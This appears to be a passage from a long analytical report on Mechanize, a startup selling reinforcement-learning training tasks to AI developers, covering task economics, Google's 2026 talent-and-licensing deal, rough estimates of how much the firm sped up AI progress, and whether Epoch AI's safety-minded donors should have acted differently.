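where *r* is the attempt's reward, *m* is the average reward of the 64 attempts and *σ* is their standard deviation. If 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The developer adjusts the model's weights according to these scores and repeats the process with thousands of other tasks.

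Mechanize says it works with major AI developers but doesn't name them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular model improved after training on Mechanize's tasks.

### Why good tasks are scarce

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, tried to work out how much a developer should pay for one task. They started from the computing cost of training on it:

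cost = tokens per attempt × price per token × attempts per run × number of runs.

They priced computing power at $15 per million tokens, the rate xAI charged customers for Grok 4, since xAI could have sold the same computing power at that price. They assumed 64 attempts per run and five runs over the life of a task. By their account, an attempt at an advanced task already took about 100,000 tokens, which comes to $96 per run, or $480 over the task's life. They expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, which would raise the lifetime cost to $2,400.

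They argued that a developer about to spend $2,400 on computing would be foolish to save money by using a $100 task that teaches the model little. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and would prefer specialists who spend months in one field over cheap contractors or automatic generation.

The forecast of longer attempts relied on Epoch's observation that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. Epoch published that trend for anyone to use, and its former staff used it to persuade AI companies to spend more on training tasks. This is a small but unusually clear example of people using trend data to argue for investment in AI capabilities.

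The founders sell expensive tasks, so they had an interest in the conclusion, and their arithmetic is open to question. xAI's price to customers includes a markup. If computing costs a developer only a third of what it charges, the $2,400 figure falls to $800. Needing both tasks and computing also doesn't mean that developers should spend similar amounts on them. One critic expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on the computing for reinforcement learning, because it is much easier to buy more chips than to get more good tasks. Barber and Denain heard prices of mostly $200 to $2,000 a task, below the few thousand dollars that the founders predicted.

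Their point about quality is stronger. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* explains that a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token. In reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer checks, a model may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any. If a model passes a task with probability *p*, the result of one attempt provides

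−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit when the model passes half the time, and is only about 0.12 bits when it passes once in 64 attempts. An engineer who gets the difficulty right can therefore make each attempt more than eight times as informative. But even a perfectly chosen task gives only one bit per attempt, unless the grader awards partial credit.

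Another Mechanize essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, proposes a way to get many more tasks. In what it calls *replication training*, an agent has to rebuild existing software, so the original shows what the copy should do. The emulator test is similar, because correct behavior is whatever the real console does. The engineer still has to check the grader but doesn't have to invent the project.

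Replication training is less suitable for work that has no original to copy. In their launch announcement, the founders also promised to simulate coordinating with colleagues, changing priorities after an interruption, and tasks "that lack clear criteria for success". Mechanize's known work is mostly in software, where success is easiest to check and other suppliers can compete most easily.

### The founders' case for speed

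Mechanize's founders want to automate work quickly because they expect it to make people much richer. They estimate that workers earn about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide, and they predict "vast abundance" if AI can do that work. Besiroglu told the New York Times that he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", although the founders thought it could take 10 to 30 years. If they are right about the benefits, each year of delay leaves people poorer than they would otherwise be.

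Asked about wages, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that people would become more valuable in roles AI can't perform, and that they also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The first answer is plausible if AI automates only some work, but Mechanize aims to automate all of it, which would leave no such roles. The second is little comfort to people who own no property and would depend on what governments chose to give them. One critic also warned that if full automation made people's labor useless, whoever holds power would lose a reason to trade with them instead of taking what they own.

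The founders also expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary work and not from "geniuses in a data center". An investor in Mechanize said he worried much more about the geniuses than about economically useful AI. This distinction is less reassuring because Mechanize started with programming. AI researchers write a great deal of software, so better programming agents also help developers build the more powerful systems that the investor worries about.

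*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* argues that the disagreement is partly about values. Kulveit thinks Mechanize's founders believe that future AIs will matter morally simply because they have goals, and so wouldn't see AI replacing humans as a great loss. Someone replied that the founders seem to have held similar views well before they started the company. If so, they probably didn't adopt these views to justify the business.

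### Whether one company can change the course of technology

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, October 2025) argues that nobody can limit AI to tools that assist workers, because agents that replace workers entirely will be so useful that somebody will build them. Mechanize's founders wrote that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. In support, they noted that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed telephone patents on the same day, and that the Aztecs and the Spanish had both developed intensive agriculture and hierarchical states after 10,000 years of separation.

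In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects the idea that technology determines everything and says people can choose which technologies to develop first. He runs an AI startup, so he isn't opposed to building AI. *Human agency at stake* concedes more to the founders by accepting that automation is inevitable, but it argues that technological paths can lead to different outcomes, partly because some people have far more influence than others.

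The founders' examples don't show that timing is unimportant, even if the founders are right about where technology is heading. The Aztecs and the Spanish may have been developing in similar directions, but the Spanish had steel weapons and ocean-going ships first, which helped them conquer the Aztecs. People can also want more time to prepare for something they consider certain.

The telephone example supports the founders' view better. Without Bell, Gray would probably have produced a telephone at about the same time, so one inventor may hardly affect when an invention arrives. But if Mechanize has equally little influence, it also does little to bring abundance sooner. The founders can't reassure people who fear acceleration by saying the company has little effect, and also claim it was worth starting because its effect is large.

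### The deal with Google

Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a $500 million valuation. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) links to the company's announcement of the investment. The investment bought only about 1.8% of the company, so investors could agree to the high valuation without risking much money.

On August 5, Business Insider reported that Google and Mechanize were discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, citing four people familiar with the talks. Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff to evaluate and develop Google's models, and get a non-exclusive license to its technology. Mechanize would keep its technology and remain a separate company, free to supply Google's competitors. Google and Mechanize declined to comment.

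Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to a later Business Insider report summarized by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile listed August as his start date at Google DeepMind, and more than ten Mechanize engineers reportedly moved too. They work mainly on *mid-training*, a stage between a model's first training on huge amounts of text and its final tuning. Mechanize has a new chief executive, surnamed Assadi, and IT之家 expects it to continue operating without its founding team. The site gives no final price, and the $1.5 billion figure comes from the negotiations.

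Google has made several deals of this kind. Reuters' *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* reports that Google paid $2.4 billion in 2025 to license technology from the programming startup Windsurf and hire several key staff. Google paid Contextual AI $80 million to $90 million for a license and to hire more than 20 researchers. These deals don't require review by American antitrust regulators, unlike the purchase of a controlling stake.

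### What the price shows

If Google paid $1.5 billion, that was about $43 million for each of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees, compared with at most $4.5 million for each researcher it hired from Contextual. Part of the money was for technology and some may have gone to investors, so these figures overstate what Google paid for the staff. Even so, Google seems to have valued Mechanize's skills far more than Contextual's.

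This is evidence that those skills were scarce. Google's managers know where their models fail and what other suppliers offer, so they would have had little reason to discuss such a sum if another supplier could quickly have given them equally good tasks and advice. Dean's reported investment may have made Google better informed about Mechanize than most buyers, or just more favorable toward it.

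But the price mostly reflects how much Google would gain, which can be very different from how much AI as a whole would advance. Suppose a better programming model would bring Google an extra $10 billion in profit, and hiring Mechanize's staff would raise Google's chance of building one by 15 percentage points. The deal would then be worth $1.5 billion to Google. But if most of that profit came from customers who would otherwise have used Claude Code or Codex, the best programming agent available to them might be no better than before.

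Google also had unusual reasons to hurry, so it may have been willing to pay a great deal to save a few months. Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next flagship model, was months behind a June launch target. Noam Shazeer, who had co-led Gemini, had left for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left for Anthropic. Dean had just left to start his own company with several other senior researchers.

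The price also doesn't measure what Mechanize's tasks had achieved by then, because Google was paying for work it hoped the staff would do later. Mechanize doesn't appear to have published any comparison of a model before and after training on its tasks, though the academic paper on SWE-Gym includes one for its own tasks.

### What other suppliers would have provided

Mechanize has many competitors. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* lists it with Fleet, DeepTune, Bespoke Labs, Habitat, Turing, Preference Model and others. Older data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor compete for the same budgets. Some RL environments imitate software such as Slack, Gmail and Salesforce, and a supplier can combine several into one realistic job. For example, an agent might be halfway through writing a program when a simulated colleague asks on Slack for a different feature.

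Investors kept funding new suppliers after Google hired Besiroglu. Plato, which builds simulated workplaces, raised $16 million in October 2026 from a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). That was more than Mechanize had raised in April. Plato's funding suggests that a customer who lost access to Mechanize could find other suppliers, though not necessarily equally good ones.

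The number of tasks Mechanize could make also limits its likely effect. If 30 of its 35 employees each finished one task a week for 50 weeks, they would make 1,500 a year. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion on environments in one year, which would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Mechanize's output would be 0.3% of that number. Its tasks are probably better than average, because an engineer who earns $300,000 a year costs about $6,000 a week, and at ordinary prices the company would probably have to sell each task several times to cover that. If each of its tasks is worth ten ordinary ones, its share rises to 3%.

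A rough estimate of the acceleration is then

days gained per year = 365 × *a* × *m* × (1 − *q*),

where *a* is the share of a developer's progress that depends on training environments, *m* is Mechanize's share of their value, and *q* is the part of its contribution that rivals or the developer's own staff would have supplied anyway. Nobody has measured any of these, so the inputs below are guesses.

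| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress that depends on environments (*a*) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Mechanize's share of their value (*m*) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Part that others would have supplied (*q*) | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Days gained per year | 0.04 | 0.7 | 9 |

Mechanize was in business for about 16 months before Besiroglu's move, and for much of that time it presumably had fewer than 35 employees. The middle case gives roughly one day of acceleration over that period, and the high case gives less than two weeks. Both figures are for a developer that bought the tasks. If only a company trailing the leaders bought them, Mechanize didn't directly speed up the most capable systems.

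The estimate would be far too low if Mechanize had learned to make a kind of task that nobody else was close to making. The price Google discussed is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Some people expect a sudden jump once developers replace poor environments with good ones, but *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better environments are unlikely to make AI progress much faster than its existing trend. Developers have presumably been improving their environments all along, so past progress would already include some of the gains.

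Mechanize's net effect also depends on what its founders and engineers would have done otherwise. They might have taken jobs at AI companies in 2025, as Besiroglu eventually did, and worked on training there. In that case, the net effect is the difference between what they achieved at Mechanize and what they would have achieved at a large developer. It could even be negative if they would have been more productive with a large developer's computers and unreleased models.

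The Google deal may have a larger effect than anything Mechanize sold before. A dozen engineers are a small part of Google's AI staff, but they can now see how Gemini fails and change its training directly. If they help Google catch up in programming three months sooner, OpenAI and Anthropic might respond by spending more on their next models or testing them less before release.

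## Should Epoch's funders have acted differently?

When Mechanize launched, critics blamed Epoch's donors as well as the company's founders. The largest donors wanted to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but they had helped pay the salaries of people who now wanted to speed up AI development.

### The grants

Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more:

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose, if not general support |
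|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Coefficient Giving | $1,960,000 | |
| February 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $188,558 | |
| March 2023 | Carl Shulman | $100,000 | |
| April 2023 | Coefficient Giving | $6,922,565 | |
| April 2024 | Coefficient Giving | $4,132,488 | |
| September 2024 | Sentinel Bio | $80,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| January 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | |
| January 2025 | Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | |
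| January 2025 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | Pilot for a new benchmark |
| March 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $8,500,000 | |
| September 2025 | Sentinel Bio | $85,000 | Tracking biological AI models |
| December 2025 | Girish Sastry | $100,000 | Robotics research |
| December 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems |
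| March 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| May 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $195,000 | |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $22,732,096 | |
| October 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $451,000 | |

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch about $13.3 million before April 2025, roughly 91% of the donations listed for that period. It gave $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and about $26.1 million between March and October 2026. More than half of its $47.8 million total came at least ten months after the launch.

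Epoch lists the $4,132,488 grant under April 2024, while Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) gives an award date of February 2025 and a two-year term. Epoch's finances fit the earlier date better. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it raised $10.3 million in 2025 from donors and collaborators. The other donations listed for that year already come to just under $10 million, so another $4.1 million would exceed the reported total unless Epoch spread some grants over several years in its accounts.

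The date of the $8.5 million grant affects what the funder could have known. By February 2025, Epoch had admitted not telling FrontierMath's contributors about the benchmark's corporate sponsor, and its director, Jaime Sevilla, had publicly called slowing down AI a mistake. The grant came after both events in any case.

Nobody has produced evidence that Coefficient Giving paid for Mechanize. Barnett wrote that the company was a new entity with its own funding and that none of the donations behind his earlier work supported it. One forum commenter accused the founders of more or less using Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea, but softened the claim when asked for a source. The commenter still thought the founders had probably done some early work on the idea while on Epoch salaries, but couldn't find proof that they had worked directly on automating jobs there.

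### Did safety money train the founders?

It is easier to argue that donors paid for the founders' training. *Announcing Epoch*, Epoch's 2022 launch post, names Besiroglu as one of seven founding members, so he spent almost three years there before Mechanize. While the founders were at Epoch, its newsletter published an essay arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, and that argument became Mechanize's pitch. In 2025 Epoch also released GATE, a model of the whole economy in which investment in AI leads to more automation, and the extra output funds further investment. Mechanize's business idea seems to have grown at least partly out of research that donors supported.

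It is less clear that this money was meant for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* places the grant in the funder's program on "potential risks from advanced AI", but describes Epoch's work as investigating trends in machine learning and forecasting *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* places the $188,558 grant in the same program. Neither short description says that Epoch should slow AI down or that its staff should avoid speeding it up. Barnett said in his own defense that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid him contained no such condition.

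He also rejected the idea that an employee owes lasting loyalty to a former employer's donors. One commenter replied with the example of a new lawyer who joins an environmental charity, spends several years building skills and a reputation at its expense, then moves straight to a timber company for much higher pay. Many people would call that a betrayal even if the lawyer broke no contract. Governments often restrict what officials can do for a while after they leave, partly because even the appearance of misconduct damages trust.

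The example is a good reply to Barnett's general claim, since people recognize some obligations that outlast a job. But it fits Epoch badly, because Epoch never campaigned against faster AI the way an environmental charity openly opposes the timber company. The commenter who proposed the example would probably not have blamed Barnett, for similar reasons.

The donors' contribution to acceleration also depends on what Mechanize's founders would have learned elsewhere. Epoch's team had published its first large study of training compute before the organization launched. If half of what Mechanize achieved depended on its founders' time at Epoch, the donors are responsible for about half a day of acceleration, based on the earlier middle estimate of roughly one day. That is small compared with the value most of them would put on several years of good data.

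### Did Mechanize use what donors paid for?

Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay Epoch to use its benchmarks. Barnett answered that the company didn't plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs. A critic thought the word "meaningful" left room for some use. Barnett considered this unfair because he had denied the accusation and nobody had offered evidence for it.

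A later forum comment mentions a post on X that supposedly implied Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch, but it gives no contract or price. Epoch's client list doesn't include Mechanize, though it may omit small jobs. If there was a sale, Mechanize used something donors had paid for, but Epoch at least received money for it.

Epoch and Mechanize did later build similar tests. METR paid Epoch to develop a benchmark that checks whether AI can complete whole software projects, not just fix bugs, and Mechanize's console emulator task has the same aim. This similarity is weak evidence of copying, because models were outgrowing shorter programming tasks by 2025 and many people therefore wanted longer ones.

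Mechanize's founders used one of Epoch's published trends to argue that AI companies should spend more on training tasks. But anyone could have used it too, and donors had paid Epoch to publish such trends.

Mechanize could also do harm without using any of Epoch's private material. *casebash's Shortform*, on an effective altruism forum, called the startup "a massive burning of the commons". The worry was about trust. People tell forecasters more if they don't expect them to use the information in a startup, and donors are more willing to support researchers with varied opinions if those researchers don't later work against them. If outside researchers now tell Epoch less because of Mechanize, Epoch's forecasts will be a little worse. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the organizations that hired Epoch in 2025 and 2026 evidently still trusted it.

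### Did Epoch change after it took the money?

Epoch's early supporters had some reason to think it would avoid work that might speed up AI. In 2022, it told them that it wanted to inform "AI strategy" and was working closely with Open Philanthropy. One reader of the launch post worried that Epoch might make people more excited about building larger models, and noted that the Economist had covered Epoch's work under the headline "The blessings of scale". A member of the team replied that Epoch had dropped a project or cut information from an article at least three times, for reasons such as not wanting to draw attention to the topic.

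But the same discussion showed that Epoch favored openness. The team member said that three long internal debates about particular publications had led to no substantive change. The discussion also included an argument that people in AI safety had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more because they already had huge incentives to do so.

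Epoch's current policy is more explicit. Epoch calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI is good, and accepts that many of its projects "may help advance the state of the art". Its examples are FrontierMath, its studies of what could prevent further scaling, and its research on scaling laws.

This policy doesn't contradict what Epoch told supporters in 2022, because an organization can be neutral about AI progress but drop an unusually risky project. But Epoch's funding page doesn't say whether it still drops such projects, which a donor who valued that practice would want to know.

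Sevilla's views did change. In April 2025, in the discussion that followed the launch, he wrote that he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of those risks as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but had often changed his mind and couldn't announce every change. He now supported faster development on the whole. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he worried that power would become concentrated and people would gradually lose influence.

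Some of his other comments upset donors more. He wrote that he cared "selfishly" about his friends and family benefiting from AI, and that a ten-year delay could make a big difference to the health of his older relatives. He considered an imaginary deal in which waiting 100 years would cut the chance that AI turns out badly for the world from 15% to 1%. He would refuse it because nearly everyone he knew would die while waiting. He would seriously consider the deal if it cut the risk a hundredfold. He added that he didn't think people actually face this choice.

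One critic argued that people whose work imposes risks on others should be impartial, just as a legislator should not give extra weight to her own mother. Another commenter replied that Epoch can't speed up AI for Sevilla's relatives alone. If AI helps them, it helps everyone alive, so his preference is for people alive now over people born later. This is a good reply to the charge of favoritism, but donors who give future generations the same weight would still disagree with him, since they would happily accept the 100-year deal.

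Sevilla insisted that his views were not Epoch's, and he stayed at Epoch when the others left. But when Epoch shared Mechanize's announcement and wished the founders luck, some people took it as an endorsement.

Epoch's defenders replied that it had never promised to be a safety group, which seems right. The critics' best evidence against this is that Epoch raised money from effective altruists in 2023 and was still recruiting among them in December 2024, apparently without telling them that its leaders might welcome faster AI. Readers of those appeals could easily have assumed that Epoch shared more of their views than it did. That supports a complaint about unclear communication, but it doesn't show that Epoch broke a promise.

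Donors also got the research they had paid for. Epoch AI reports more than 100 publications in 2025, including 38 short data studies and 40 newsletter issues, as well as briefings for members of Congress. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's work on AI governance, said that its strategy depends heavily on when powerful AI will arrive and that it often used estimates from Epoch's reports. A researcher at another institute said people of all camps in Washington trusted Epoch. Epoch chose these testimonials, but Muehlhauser's comment is good evidence that Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder, used the research.

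### What did the funders know?

Some commenters thought that funders who worried about the opinions of Epoch's staff should have asked about them or demanded a guarantee. Outsiders can't tell whether the funders did either, because the published grant descriptions are only a few sentences long and could easily leave out private questions or conditions.

Whether the funders should have acted differently depends partly on when the statements were made. The earliest statement by Sevilla that critics cited, in which he called a slowdown a mistake, dates from January 2025. By then, according to Epoch's dates, Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $13.2 million. One critic who had cited the January post conceded that it was weak evidence of Epoch's earlier values. The founders also discussed their views on Epoch's podcast before the launch. One listener thought the last hour of a long debate between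 Barnett and Erdil came close to openly mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk. In a video from a few weeks before the launch, one of the founders predicted that AI as capable as people was still 30 to 40 years away.

Barnett seems to have voiced his views earlier. Commenters described him as very open about his unusual opinions and said, without giving dates, that all three founders had doubted the standard arguments for a while. These statements support the founders' claim that they hadn't hidden their views, but they can't show that funders knew in 2022 or 2023 what Epoch's director would believe in 2025.

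But Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to find out. Tom Davidson, who worked there, advised Epoch from the beginning. By January 2026, he and Ajeya Cotra were two of the four members of Epoch's board. Cotra had surveyed experts about acceleration before Open Philanthropy funded new benchmarks in 2023, so she knew about the concern.

Open Philanthropy had also said that it didn't require the people it funded to agree with it. In late 2024, a member of its AI governance staff wrote that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with basic premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. The staff member also wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed substantial regulation, but listed Epoch as an example of "basic knowledge production", as distinct from advocacy.

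Open Philanthropy's later grants suggest that it didn't regret this. It tripled its annual support, which a funder that felt deceived would be very unlikely to do, and its October 2026 grant was by far its largest to Epoch. So the charge that Open Philanthropy failed to notice who worked at Epoch is weak. A fairer criticism is that it didn't explain publicly how much acceleration it would accept from Epoch, and why. Smaller donors, who had less access to Epoch's staff, may have taken Open Philanthropy's support as a sign that somebody had vetted Epoch.

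### What donors have said about acceleration

Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a response to the criticism over Mechanize. But its leaders have explained why it funds work both to gain the benefits of AI and to reduce the risks, in two posts that the editor, Jeremy Klemin, highlighted in its November 2025 newsletter. That position is compatible with supporting a neutral forecaster, but it leaves open how the funder would weigh a project that does some of each.

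The Survival and Flourishing Fund also seems to have said nothing publicly about Mechanize, and both of its listed grants came a year or more after the launch. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave Epoch $600,000 three months before the launch. He has discussed acceleration in relation to his own investments in AI companies, including Anthropic, and described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that well-known founders can raise money without him, and that his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments should do well. He accepted that this policy can be fairly criticized when many investors reason the same way, because their combined choices can matter even if no single one does. His argument doesn't fully apply to Epoch, which depended on a few donors and would have had more trouble replacing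 them.

The fullest assessment by a donor comes from a *regrantor*, a person who gives away money on behalf of others, on the funding platform Manifund. Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* praises the quality of Epoch's work and considers two ways the work could do harm. Epoch might convince more people that AI is important enough to race for, or show competitors that they are falling behind.

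The regrantor thought the first danger was small because most people already believed that AI was a big deal. On the second, the regrantor pointed out that the leader also learns from good information that it is ahead. The regrantor's example was the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had more missiles. Like Christiano, the regrantor expected AI companies to learn less from published results than outsiders would.

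These are reasonable arguments, but the regrantor gave only a token amount and claimed no expertise in the area. The regrantor saw it as a promising sign of Epoch's reach that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had used its graphs in a slide deck. Someone worried about investment in AI might count the same slides against Epoch. Another Epoch project also has two uses. Google DeepMind commissioned a method for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. Rohin Shah, a researcher there, said the company uses it to understand unreleased models and make a wide variety of decisions, and was exploring whether it could be used to forecast dangerous capabilities.

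No major donor to METR appears to have published a similar assessment. A critic who thought METR received too much money repeated the argument that good elicitation amounts to competitive work on agents. Someone replied that Claude Opus 4 had scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, compared with 74% in a stronger setup. This exchange concerns how much METR's methods add to a model's performance, but the larger uncertainty for a donor is how much money METR's trend data might attract to AI development.

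### Would safeguards have helped?

Funders could ask about the views of an organization's staff before giving it money. Asking in 2022 might have revealed that some people at Epoch doubted the usual arguments about AI risk, but Sevilla could not have reported opinions he didn't yet hold. Besiroglu was part of the leadership from the start, so refusing to support him would have meant refusing to support Epoch as it then was. Open Philanthropy would probably have made the grant anyway, given what it said about disagreement.

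The main harm from choosing researchers by their views would be worse forecasts. An Epoch employee warned that this is likely to create an intellectual bubble. If a funder supports only people who expect powerful AI soon and fear it, the funder learns very little from their agreement. Candidates would also learn which views to express. When one funder provides around 90% of an organization's donations, even a friendly question about opinions can sound like a condition of funding.

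Asking candidates about their views would also turn away many harmless people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecasting organization has 40 good candidates, four of whom would later start or join a company that speeds up AI. It rejects three of those four because of their views, along with 12 people who have similar views but would never make such a move, and it may still hire the fourth. Asking candidates what they would do with confidential information and whether they plan to start a company would exclude fewer people and address the concern more directly.

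Grant agreements could limit the reuse of funded work by forbidding departing staff to take unpublished test problems or use what outsiders told them in confidence. Such rules would be a small burden, and many employers already have them. They would not have stopped Mechanize unless its founders needed that private material, and there is no evidence that they did. The founders could still have used published trends and their general skills.

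A broader rule would have affected Mechanize but caused other problems. The middle estimate in the last section implies that having Epoch's staff agree to wait a year before working on AI training would have saved about 0.7 days. Epoch would probably have had to pay more to hire people, or would have lost some of them to AI companies that didn't require this promise. Most donors to AI safety would also not want a general duty not to use one's experience against a former employer's interests because, as one commenter noted, it would apply to people who leave OpenAI and then warn the public about it.

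Disclosing industry contracts would have made a difference in the FrontierMath dispute, because contributors could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI and donors could have asked who would see the answers. It would not have affected Mechanize, which was not a client when its founders worked at Epoch. Some companies may refuse to hire an evaluator that names its clients, but Epoch now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access and still has plenty of corporate work.

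Epoch AI's disclosures name its larger clients but would be more useful if they also said what each paid. If its 2025 fundraising total and its donor list use the same accounting, all its clients, its unlisted small donors and the Schmidt Sciences grant together account for only about $0.3 million. That seems low for 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Publishing the amounts would show donors how much of the budget comes from AI companies.

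Shorter grants would probably not have changed Open Philanthropy's decisions, because it already had frequent chances to reconsider. It made six grants to Epoch in less than three years, and by Epoch's dates, consecutive grants were never more than a year apart. Shorter grants would have made it harder for Epoch to hire people and plan long projects. They could also have made its research less trustworthy, because a forecaster who needs the same donor's approval every few months has more reason to avoid conclusions that the donor dislikes.

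One commenter asked whether Epoch should have returned unspent donations if its views had changed since it received them. If Epoch spent no faster in 2022 and 2023 than in 2024, at least $4 million of Open Philanthropy's first $13.3 million was still unspent when Mechanize launched. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, 70% more than the year before, which implies about $2.9 million in 2024.

A refund clause makes sense when an organization abandons the work that donors paid for. If a progressive campaign group moves toward the center, its old donors can fairly object to paying for the new campaign. Epoch kept producing the same kind of research, so the case for a refund was much weaker. Its main funder gave it another $8.5 million in the same month, so that funder was very unlikely to ask for the first $4 million back. A clause that applied to changes of opinion would also have punished Sevilla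 for speaking honestly about his, and given any later director who changed their mind a strong reason to keep quiet.

Finally, funders could survey outside experts, as Cotra did in 2023. Most of her respondents supported funding benchmarks of agents, which developers can use more directly than a database of past models, so they would probably have supported funding Epoch too. Even in a careful survey, respondents could not have predicted that Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil would leave to start a company, and answering would have taken busy people's time. A survey would be more useful for a single risky project, such as a new benchmark of complete software jobs, because the funder could respond by funding it only if its tasks stay private.
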